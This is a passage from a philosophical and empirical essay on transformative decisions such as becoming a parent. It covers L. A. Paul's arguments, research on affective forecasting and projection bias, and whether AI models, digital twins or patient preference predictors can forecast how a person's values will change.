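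A simple way to do this is to add one entry to the list for everything she has not thought of. If *q* is the probability of that entry, *u* is its value, and *K* is the expected value of parenthood considering only the outcomes she can describe, then

EV(child) = (1 − *q*)*K* + *qu*.

Suppose that *K* is 4, Mara's present rating, and that *u* could be anything from 0 to 10. If *q* is 0.2, the total is between 3.2 and 5.2, so childlessness at 6 is better whatever *u* is. If *q* is 0.5, the total is between 2 and 7, so the unforeseen part could change the answer. Mara can sometimes choose without knowing a value, then, if she can put limits on it. Paul would doubt that Mara can do this, because Paul thinks the unknown part might outweigh everything else. Villiger has defended Paul on this point.

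Mara does have some help in setting those limits, because millions of parents have already made the discoveries she would make as a parent and can tell her how much they mattered. The first vampire would have had nobody to ask. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would have nobody to ask either, if it extrapolated people who had "grown up farther together" than anyone has so far.

### What an outside observer can predict

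Predicting Mara's preferences is a different task from making her choice. Step 4 concerns what someone needs in order to put her own value on an experience, while an observer only has to work out what value Mara will put on it. An observer who has never had a child may know as little as she does about what parenthood is like, but can still predict that value from evidence that reliably goes along with it, such as what similar people said and did after having children. In the same way, a doctor who has never had a migraine can predict that a patient with one will want to lie down in a dark room.

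Paul allows for this possibility in two places. In a footnote, she accepts that Jackson's Mary, with all of science available to her, might be able to work out what beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets this aside because ordinary people don't have that information. She also imagines that a perfect physical duplicate of you has a child and then tells you what values to assign. You could then use decision theory, even though the duplicate probably couldn't teach you what having a child is like. Paul dismisses such "sci-fi" cases as irrelevant to real decisions, but they are relevant to an outside predictor because they show that someone who has not had the experience could in principle learn the values.

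Paul doubts that better research would solve the problem for people deciding whether to have a child. She thinks they need a kind of self-knowledge they can't have beforehand to know whether they will be among those who benefit. An observer might not need that self-knowledge. People sometimes predict their friends' reactions better than the friends do, without any special access to what those reactions feel like.

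Even a correct prediction of Mara's later rating doesn't settle whether that rating should count now, as with the pill that would make her love counting gravel. Paul makes the same point about frontal lobotomies, which seem to leave people very content. The Mystery Closet's customers presumably come out with much the same preferences they went in with, which makes their reports useful to Mary. But the bite may have produced the vampires' enthusiasm. Dougherty and colleagues agree that changing preferences raise a serious problem, but point out that it would arise even if people knew exactly what the new experience was like.

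### Would the choice still be hers?

Suppose Mara believes the prediction and has a child because of it. Paul's remaining worry is that her choice would not be authentic. Paul describes Anne, who has always thought that having a child would make her miserable, but has one because she has evidence that it will maximize her utility. Paul finds this bizarre because Anne has to ignore her own feelings about what that life would be like. According to Villiger's survey, the view in Paul's book is that the choice would be inauthentic even if Anne somehow knew exactly how much she would value the outcome, because she would have to arrive at that value by imagining the outcome for herself.

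Dougherty and colleagues do not find Anne bizarre, because she expected to be miserable, then got new evidence and changed her mind. They distinguish deciding by imagining yourself in a situation from deciding in order to satisfy your own desires. Authenticity may well require the second, but Anne can do that using other people's reports. Friedman similarly argues that when someone badly wants a child and acts on that desire, her decision seems to be her own, however the desire arose and whether or not she can imagine the result.

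Many people feel something like Paul's concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) that asked participants to consider choosing between two romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method described to them as accurate, and the other felt right. Participants strongly favored the one who felt right, and saw the choice as involving authenticity. This suggests that people may resist even an accurate prediction about an important personal choice. It doesn't show that they are right to resist it, and following a gut feeling is different from imagining a future life in detail.

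Krister Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), question whether what a life feels like should matter so much. They think only a "texture fetishist" would let it override everything else. Paul replies that these choices often involve giving up something important, such as part of a career, and that people reasonably want to understand what they would get in return.

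In the same reply, Paul describes authenticity in a way that no longer requires people to imagine the outcome accurately. Choosing authentically means understanding that the choice may change you in ways you can't foresee. Someone who becomes a parent authentically does so because she wants to discover who she will become. Someone who declines may prefer to remain who she is, even if she would have been happier as a parent. Critics object that this does not help a person choose between two transformative options. They also ask why the unknown experience of being a parent couldn't outweigh the value of discovery if it could outweigh everything else.

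This later view leaves room for predictions. Paul says that people should listen to research on what is likely to make them happy, so Mara could take into account an assistant's accurate forecast that she would come to rate parenthood at 9. But Paul also says that what kind of person to be isn't something that "experts, or even other people, should decide for you". An assistant that steered Mara into parenthood without asking would be making that choice for her, even if its forecast were perfect.

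## How well do people predict their own later feelings and wants?

An extrapolation could begin with Mara's own forecasts. She knows herself better than most other people know her, and a helper can get her forecasts by asking. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. They have tested it by asking people how happy or unhappy an event would make them, then comparing the answers with what people report afterward.

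Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the research on this question, break a forecast into four parts in *Affective Forecasting* (2003): whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. People predict very accurately whether a feeling will be good or bad, according to *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a group that studies well-being. They are worse at predicting its strength and duration.

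### Breakups, tenure and a lost election

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared forecasts and reports of general happiness after several events that people care about, all rated from 1 to 7.

| Event | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a breakup | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Six months into a new relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| First five years after failing to get tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
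| First five years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| One month after one's candidate lost | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| One month after one's candidate won | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The figures on relationships come from 532 psychology students in Texas. Those who had never been through a breakup expected one to make them much less happy, but students who had recently had one were about as happy as everybody else. The tenure forecasts come from 33 assistant professors, who expected too much joy from success and too much misery from failure. They expected the difference in happiness between the two outcomes to fade, and their forecasts for years six to ten were about right. The comparison with people who had failed to get tenure in the previous five years is shaky because only seven of them sent back complete answers.

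Another problem with these results is that the people who made the forecasts were not the people who reported their feelings. Students who dread breakups may work hard to avoid them, so those who had been through one may have been mostly less sensitive people. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters forecast their feelings about the 1994 race for governor of Texas and reported them a month later, and none of them could choose the result. But the study is tiny, because the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters by telephone.

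The losing voters also failed to foresee a change in their opinions, not just in their mood, and this mistake is closer to Mara's situation. Before the election they rated how good a governor George W. Bush would be, and predicted that his winning would not change their minds. A month after he won, their average rating had risen from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, although he had not yet taken office.

Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call *immune neglect*. People have many ways of making bad news bearable, such as deciding that a former partner was never right for them. These work best when people don't notice using them, so people leave them out of their forecasts. In one experiment, students either received or imagined receiving an unflattering verdict on their personality from a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A program's verdict should be easier to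 dismiss, but students who only imagined the verdict expected to feel equally bad whichever source it came from.

Another cause is *focalism*, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much everything else will affect us. Football fans who imagine a big win think about the game and overlook their deadlines at work. Focalism may matter less for parenthood, because a child stays on people's minds much longer than a game does. Coping may matter more, because parents who find the life hard can't easily leave it and have a lot to gain from seeing it positively.

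### Life on dialysis

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied people with kidney failure, which can last for years. Patients typically spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood. Earlier research had found that patients rated their quality of life higher than healthy people expected, but the patients might have been exaggerating for their own sake or for their caregivers' sake.

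Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. For a week, the computers beeped at random times, and each person rated the mood they had been in just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined living on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38. They were wrong even about whether life would be pleasant or unpleasant overall, which people usually predict correctly.

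The patients also overestimated what they would have averaged if they had never been ill. They guessed 1.16, well above the healthy group's actual average. They had adapted to dialysis more than they realized.

This affects how we should read two of the ratings in Mara's table, because in each she is rating a life she isn't living. As a parent, she rates the childless life at 2, and after staying childless, she rates life with a child at 3. The parent can at least remember being childless, but most of the patients could presumably remember being healthy, and they still overestimated how good being healthy would feel.

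The study measured mood, but Riis and colleagues mention that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity. An illness might damage any of these without making someone's average day less pleasant. The patients thought they would be happier if they were healthy, so most of them presumably still wanted a working kidney. An adviser who looked only at their moods would conclude that dialysis had left them almost no worse off.

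### How present tastes get into forecasts

Three economists, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that one pattern fits nearly all the evidence on how people mispredict their tastes. People usually know which way their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much. In the economists' model, *c* is what a person has or does, *s* is the state that her tastes are in, and *u*(*c*, *s*) is the utility she gets from *c* in that state. If she is in state *s′* now and will be in state *s* later, the utility she predicts is

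ũ(*c*, *s* | *s′*) = (1 − *a*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *a* *u*(*c*, *s′*).

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes that her tastes will never change.

Suppose Mara has never seen her table and has to forecast her later ratings. As a parent she would rate life with a child at 9, and she rates it at 4 now, so she predicts 9(1 − *a*) + 4*a*, which is 9 − 5*a*. If she stayed childless she would rate that life at 7, and she rates it at 6 now, so she predicts 7 − *a*. When *a* is 0.2, her forecasts are 8 for having the child and 6.8 for childlessness. When *a* is 0.8, they are 5 and 6.2. The two forecasts are equal at 6.5 when *a* is 0.5. So two women with the same present tastes and the same possible futures could make opposite choices because one projects her present tastes more strongly.

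Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate the bias with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among workers who were hungry and expected to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% chose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten then too. The figure was 42% for hungry workers who expected to be full and 56% for full workers who expected to be hungry. If we treat these percentages as a rough measure of taste, *a* was about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

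Experiments with coffee mugs resemble Mara's problem on a small scale, because people value a mug more once they own it. In a study by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, owners asked an average of $6.37 for their mugs, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, although both groups could earn money by guessing accurately. People also underestimate how much owning a mug will change their own valuation. Loewenstein and Adler had people imagine owning a mug and name a selling price, and when those people received the mug a little later, they asked for more.

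Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without the operation. Those who got a kidney later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not reported a higher one.

Crockett's *Transformative Experience* mentions data suggesting that people may do something similar when they consider a transformative choice, estimating an option's value by building on what they already value. If so, an extrapolation that uses Mara's forecasts already gives extra weight to her present tastes, whether or not its designer thinks they deserve it.

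A designer who knew *a* could remove this extra weight by solving the formula for the future rating:

future rating = (forecast − *a* × present rating) / (1 − *a*).

If Mara forecasts 6.5 for life with a child and *a* is 0.5, this gives the correct answer, 9. But the result is sensitive to errors in *a*. A designer who used 0.4 would get about 8.2, and one who used 0.6 would get 10.25, which is off the scale. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that the bias may differ from one kind of change to another, so we can learn little about parenthood from a figure for hunger. The correction also works only if people know which way their tastes will move. They may not know this even for something as familiar as noise, which people seem to expect to get used to but tend to find more and more irritating.

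Improving the forecast itself may be easier. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson found that healthy people who first thought carefully about how people adapt could make predictions about illness that were closer to patients' own reports.

### The wording of the question

Some of the error may come from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterward. Later, they report how happy they are in general, without the researchers mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people thought the first question asked how they would feel when thinking about the event.

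Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy they would be if Obama won. Just after he won, half of the students reported their general happiness and the other half reported how happy they were about his election. Both sides' forecasts were too extreme when compared with general happiness, especially those of the McCain supporters. When compared with feelings about the result, the McCain supporters' forecasts were accurate, and the Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

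The correlation between forecast and reported feelings was 0.89 when people reported how they felt about the election and 0.30 when they reported how they felt about life in general. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because it combines both candidates' supporters, and it takes little self-knowledge to predict that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's.

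Levine and colleagues asked other students a general question about a future election, and at least three quarters said they had taken it to mean their feelings about the election. Making the meaning clearer also made predictions more accurate. In a study of exam grades, students whose grade was lower than they expected had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 for the following week, and reported 6.36. Another group first answered two questions that separated their feelings about the grade from their overall mood. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error about two thirds smaller.

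Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people predicted feelings about 0.55 of a standard deviation stronger than those they later reported, and the gap was widest when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out studies that contradicted its conclusion and misclassified others. The two groups disagreed most about seven studies in which people reported their feelings about an event immediately after it. Levine and colleagues found no overall error in these studies (−0.01), but Wilson and Gilbert got 0.50 after recoding them.

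How accurate people's forecasts of their feelings appear depends on when those feelings are measured. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their forecasts averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others who read the whole article and reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the forecast. Another group read the article, then watched a neutral video for two minutes before reporting, and averaged 2.93.

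Both sides in this dispute accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. Mara might therefore predict quite well how she would feel while holding her child, but much less well how happy her life as a parent would be. Anyone who uses her forecast has to decide which of these to ask her about and make sure she understands the question.

### Predicting a change in values

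Most of these studies measured feelings, and the ones on snacks and mugs measured wants that changed with hunger or ownership. They don't show whether people can foresee a change in what matters most to them. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) comes closer to testing this. Its sample was more than 19,000 adults, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness.

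In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, including success, security and hedonism. Some then rated the values as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. Quoidbach and colleagues compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds predicted by age 40 with the change 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but was still present among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the *end of history illusion*, because people seem to believe they have only just become the person they will always be.

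They found the same pattern for personality in 7,519 people and for preferences in 7,130. The preferences were people's favorite music, food, hobby and type of vacation, and their best friend's name. The illusion may also cost people money. In a study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years. The other group said they would pay an average of $80 to see a concert within the week by the band that had been their favorite ten years before.

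Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the research relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues do have some data on actual change in personality, from an American survey that measured 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. The agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change at all. In the illusion study, the agreement between participants' present and remembered personality was 0.51, while the agreement between their present and predicted personality was 0.65. This suggests that people remember roughly how much they have changed and underestimate how much they will change. But the two groups came from different countries and answered different questionnaires, and Quoidbach and colleagues did not check remembered change against measured change for values.

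Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that people can expect to change without knowing how. If each of a person's five favorites has an independent 30% chance of changing, her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, but there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. Values raise a similar problem. A woman might think that security will come to matter more or less to her, but not know which. She might then sensibly predict the same rating she gives it today, and the study would count her as predicting no change.

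Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" in the last ten years or would change in the next ten, and the illusion appeared again. So people seem to underestimate how much they will change overall, but the evidence that they underestimate changes in their values is weaker. Either way, the illusion concerns the amount of change and not its direction, so it gives Mara a reason to trust her forecast less but no indication of what she will care about instead.

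Some wants may not exist until somebody asks about them. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, describe research in which people saw a professor's poetry reading more favorably if they had first considered whether they would pay $10 to attend than if they had first considered whether they would attend for a payment of $10. If Mara's preference for childlessness is like this, she may be basing her forecast on a preference that would have been different if she had considered a different question. McCoy and Ullman also note that people give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances when they predict behavior. Mara might think hard about what sort of mother she would be and forget that she would have different company, less free time and worse sleep.

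### Asking someone who has been there

People can predict how much they will enjoy an experience by asking somebody who has had it, instead of imagining it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Those who saw the other woman's rating predicted more accurately, although most participants thought the profile and photograph would be more useful.

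This supports the claim by Dougherty and colleagues that people can learn the value of an experience from others without knowing what it is like. But speed dating is very different from parenthood, which lasts for decades rather than a few minutes. Both women met the same man, whereas Mara can't ask anyone who has raised the child she would have. The date presumably didn't change either woman's tastes, but parenthood may have changed the parents Mara asks, as the bite may have changed Paul's vampires.

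Researchers can't close this gap by assigning people at random to become parents. Crockett notes that transformative experiences are hard to produce in a laboratory, with psychedelic drugs as a notable exception, and that researchers may have to follow people for long periods to capture lasting changes. An AI system could pool reports from many parents and do better than one stranger's rating, but any faults those reports share would carry over to its predictions.

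### Why later reports can mislead

Suppose thousands of parents who were once very like Mara rate their lives at 9. Part of that rating may come from coping. The losing voters in Texas warmed to Bush before he had done anything as governor, and parents could likewise come to value their lives for reasons that have little to do with what those lives are like. The rating would still help us predict how Mara will feel, whatever the cause of the feeling. But it would be weaker evidence that parenthood suits her, since people can also adapt to conditions that are bad for them.

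Parents may also use the scale differently from people without children. After months of broken sleep, they might rate a quiet evening "very pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule out a similar shift among their patients, but they doubted it because, in related research, the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings grew when the scales had more precise definitions. This evidence is less reassuring about Mara than about illness, where both groups can agree on what pain or tiredness is. Having a child may change her idea of a good life, and then a 9 would mean something different before and after, however the scale was labelled.

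Some parents may not admit to regret. Riis and colleagues point out that patients may not want to seem like complainers to the people they depend on. Parents have an even stronger reason to keep quiet, since their children might find out. Asking people about their mood at random moments makes it easier to answer honestly, because they don't have to admit that they made a bad decision. It also avoids memory errors. Healthy people in the dialysis study recalled their average mood for the week as 0.60, when the average they had recorded was 0.83. But even a complete record of a parent's moods wouldn't show whether she would choose to have the child again.

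## Can an AI predict the wants of someone who has not yet changed?

An AI could combine reports from thousands of parents with years of Mara's messages, searches and spending, and look for patterns that no person would notice. It would not have to rely on her own forecast or a few parents' recollections. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that this would still not let her choose rationally in Paul's sense, because the data the AI would need do not exist. His objection applies even to an AI that draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist.

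### Other people's parenthood or Mara's own record

Villiger imagines an AI that knows how often someone watches baby videos, what she has written about parenthood in her diary, and how many photographs she has taken of her friends' babies. These facts imply nothing about how much she would value having a child unless the AI also has a generalization, such as "the more someone watches baby videos, the more they will value parenthood", which it has to get from other people. The personal data only put her in a narrower reference class, and the forecast still describes how people in that class turned out.

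The AI could try to generalize from her own life instead. If she has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, it can predict that she will choose vanilla again, but she has never made a choice like becoming a parent. It might find a broader pattern, for instance that she tends to value an option more if she wrote warmly about it beforehand. Villiger sees no reason to trust this pattern for parenthood. If she can't know what parenthood is worth to her, writing warmly about it is weak evidence that she will value it.

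His dilemma is that a forecast can use other people's values about parenthood or Mara's own values about other things. He asks how anyone should choose between the two if they conflicted.

The dilemma describes the evidence behind a forecast but does not show that the forecast will be wrong. When a surgeon tells a patient how long her knee will take to heal, the estimate comes from other patients' recoveries, and her age and fitness only help the surgeon choose which patients to compare her with. The estimate can be good even though she has never had the operation. Researchers can also check whether warm words predict anything by comparing what people wrote before they had children with what they said afterward. An AI can use both kinds of evidence together, by learning from other parents how a record like Mara's relates to later life as a parent.

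Villiger has another objection, about units. In decision theory, a person's utilities have no natural zero and no natural unit, so if *u* represents her preferences, *a* + *bu* represents them equally well for any positive *b*. A parent who puts parenthood at 80 has therefore told Mara nothing until Mara can translate the number. She would need two anchors, meaning two things whose value to both women she could match up. Suppose they value a quiet evening equally, and also a week's holiday. The parent puts them at 20 and 50, and Mara at 3 and 5. Thirty of the parent's units then equal two of Mara's, and 80 becomes

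3 + (80 − 20) × 2/30 = 7.

Villiger doubts that such anchors exist. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", avoid the arithmetic, but people may understand the words differently, and liking something is only part of valuing it. He also rejects inferring preferences from choices, as streaming services do. People deciding whether to have a child do not know which option is better for them, so their choices do not reveal it.

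This objection limits what an AI could predict, but the AI could still forecast, without translating anyone's utilities, which number Mara will tick in ten years or whether she will say she would have the child again. Mara would need the translation only to weigh that forecast against what she values today.

### Would an accurate forecast be enough?

One reply to the dilemma is that it doesn't matter whose values a prediction comes from, as long as it is accurate. Villiger grants, for the sake of argument, that the prediction is accurate and that an AI could also predict how Mara's values would shift. But she might still feel that the woman in the forecast was a stranger. Some people have proposed training a language model further on her writing to make a "digital twin", then putting it through a simulated parenthood so that she could talk to it. Villiger doubts that this would bring her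 any closer to her later self than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. The twin would only imitate someone who had raised a child, and how parenthood changes a person also depends on which child she has.

Even if the twin worked, it would not settle how much authority each self has over the choice. Villiger calls this a normative issue that AI cannot answer, and he seems right, but it matters only for some uses of a forecast. If Mara had already decided to have a child, she could use an accurate prediction of her later wants to plan her parental leave or choose where to live. She would need to weigh the two selves only if she were still deciding whether to become a parent.

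### Predicting what patients would have chosen

Doctors already need to know what patients would want when they can't ask them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who has a severe brain injury. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Relatives are often supposed to choose as the patient would. According to research that Earp and colleagues cite, relatives guess the patient's choice only slightly better than chance when the medical facts don't favor one treatment.

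An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use a public survey about hypothetical treatments, along with a patient's age, sex and other characteristics, to predict what she would want. Earp and colleagues propose a personalized version, which they call the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on (given further training on) a smaller set of texts from the patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The developers could give the medical records more weight by training the model on them more times. The P4 would also predict how the patient wanted others to decide for her, including how much say she wanted her family to have.

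Earp and colleagues had not tested their proposal, which they describe as "theoretical only", but related experiments give some idea of how well it might work. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy, comparable to that of human surrogates. In one of the experiments, accuracy rose from 53% when the model had five of a patient's answers to 64% when it had ten, then levelled off.

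In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had language models predict which of two patients a particular person would give a kidney to. Showing the models 20 of that person's earlier choices produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could say they were undecided. The choices therefore contained information about the person that the language models did not use.

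Critics of the P4 argue in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that it faces a dilemma of its own, which might arise for the woman with the brain injury. If she once wrote about tube feeding, her family can read what she wrote, and if she never did, the model has to guess from texts about other things. Still, that guess could be useful if relatives' own guesses are little better than chance.

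These experiments tested whether a model could predict more answers from the same people, not whether it could predict what they would want after their values had changed. Nobody can run even the easier test on the patients who most need a P4. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody will ever know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

### How much of the individual do the models capture?

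A model can score well at predicting a person's answers just by knowing about people in general. In a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, AI agents built from long interviews reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why figures like this can mislead. If nearly everyone rates a statement at 5 or 6 out of 7, a model that always guesses the average will be close for nearly everyone, without using any information about them as individuals.

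Ahn and colleagues compared language models' predictions with a simple rule that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers to the question. The rule did better in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales of 0 to 100.

They then looked only at how far each person's answer was from the average. One dataset included people who had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, which let them separate lasting differences between people from noise. Lasting differences made up 61% of the variation, so a perfect predictor could have explained that much. The language model explained about 5%. In another dataset, it explained 0.1% when given no information about the person, 2.2% when given basic demographic facts, and 4.4% when given a full record of earlier surveys. None of the other models they tried on that dataset, including GPT-5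 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better, but they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

Another result from Ahn and colleagues bears on Villiger's dilemma. They trained a fairly simple statistical model on the same personal records, together with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. It explained 15% of the variation where the language model had explained 5%, and 9% where the language model had explained 4.4%. The comparison is not fair, because the statistical model had information that the language model lacked. But it shows that personal records become more useful when a model can also learn from how people with similar records answered the same question. For Mara, this would mean training on people whose records go back to before they had children, though even 15% is far below 61%.

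### Predicting people whose answers move

Most of this evidence comes from people who stayed roughly the same. The participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* sometimes changed, which made them harder to predict. They too chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on eight facts about each patient, such as number of children, past drinking and time spent waiting. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up repeatedly.

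When shown the same pair again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. So even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong that often. Models trained on one person's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. A language model trained on everyone's choices had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models for every group. For the least stable people, errors also tended to increase with time since training.

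A model of someone's wants can go out of date within two weeks. Whether it should follow the person's new answers depends on why the answers changed. Even a more powerful model can't infer the reason from choices alone, but asking people for their reasons might help.

Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, tried to predict changes before they happened. They asked 1,034 American adults about their own finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026, after their language model's training data ended. The system started with each person's first answers and updated them using public news. It was very good at predicting changes in the gaps between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons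 between parties.

The system was much worse at predicting which individuals would change. After allowing for where people started, the correlation was 0.089, so the predictions accounted for less than 1% of the variation. This result was probably not luck, because the predictions did better than 999 of 1,000 versions in which Lin and colleagues swapped them among people with similar starting points. But the system had no success during the first four weeks, when the news was quiet. Its limited success came in the next four, which included an election and a fall in the stock market. Confidence in the economy is also an opinion about circumstances, and can change while a person's values stay the same.

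Models have trouble predicting even whether a major change will happen. In the Fragile Families Challenge (results published in 2020), 160 teams used years of data on families to predict outcomes such as teenagers' school grades, and the best models barely beat a simple regression. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Dutch challenge with better data, in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. The best survey-based model correctly identified 66% of the people who did, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child had one.

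Those two rates give a combined score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. On government records, which don't include people's intentions, the best score was 0.59, and a fine-tuned language model did no better than older methods. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that chance alone would limit even an ideal model based on the survey to a score between 0.86 and 0.94.

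Removing stated intentions from two of the survey models reduced their accuracy substantially, and the other information could not make up for the loss. So what people say beforehand helps predict whether they will have a child. Villiger asks whether it also helps predict how they will value the child, which this challenge did not test.

None of these studies followed individuals through a transformative experience to see whether a model had predicted their new values. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) comes closer by forecasting how values shift between survey waves, but it does so for groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that existing tests of digital twins mainly measure how well they predict withheld answers or reproduce patterns of behavior. A twin could pass such a test by accurately copying Mara as she is today, yet fail to predict what she would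 be like as a parent.

### Meeting a simulated future self

Some researchers have simulated people's future selves anyway, to help them think about their decisions. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as going to law school or medical school. Most of them talked for seven to ten minutes with a simulated version of themselves from 30 years in the future. It had an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. A language model generated its memories of the life that followed one of the options. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

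Of the people who met only the self who had chosen option A, 18.4% (seven people) switched to A, compared with 8.1% (three people) of the control group. For option B, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%, though elsewhere the paper gives the control group's figure as 2.7%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling the rate of switching, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.068 and 0.054).

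The evidence is stronger for people who met both future selves. Of this group, 34.2% changed their choice in either direction, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Another group also met a future self who had taken a third option that the AI had invented, and 20% of them chose it. Only 2.7% of the control group chose something new, but nobody had suggested a new option to them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed the future selves to describe good outcomes whichever option they represented, not to forecast what would happen, and they warn people not to treat them as prophecies. They measured what participants intended to do at the end of the session but did not follow them afterward, so it is unknown whether any participant's life resembled the simulation. Only six of the 192 decisions were mainly about relationships or family.

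If the effect is real, an assistant that introduced Mara only to a contented mother with Mara's face and voice could make her more likely to have a child, even if it had no evidence of how she would find parenthood. Also introducing her to a contented childless self would be fairer, but might still unsettle a preference she had good reasons for.

### What no model gets to observe

Even if future models became far better at predicting people, some obstacles would remain, because they come from the data and the act of predicting.

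Mara will live only one of her two lives. If she has a child, researchers can find out how she rates parenthood, but not how she would have rated her life after ten more years without a child. Data from other people cannot fully replace the missing rating. Imagine two populations in which everyone would give these ratings:

| | Rating as a parent | Rating if childless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
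| Population 1, half the people | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Population 1, the other half | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Population 2, half the people | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Population 2, the other half | 5 | 7 | −2 |

Everyone in the first population gives a higher rating as a parent, while half the people in the second give a lower one. But if a lottery decided who had children, the two populations would produce identical data. In both, half the parents would report 9 and half 5, while half the childless people would report 7 and half 3. A good model might find a trait that separated the two halves, and then the populations would look different. But the same problem would remain within any group of people the model could not tell apart. A detailed enough simulation of Mara might get both of her lives right, but nobody could check the one she didn't live.

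People who choose to become parents differ from people who don't. Suppose some people would rate parenthood 9 and the rest would rate it 4, and that the first group makes up 80% of parents but only 30% of childless people. Parents would then give an average rating of 8, while childless people would give an average of 5.5 if they had children. A model trained on parents' ratings would predict 8 for a typical childless person. More data on parents would increase the model's confidence but wouldn't correct the error.

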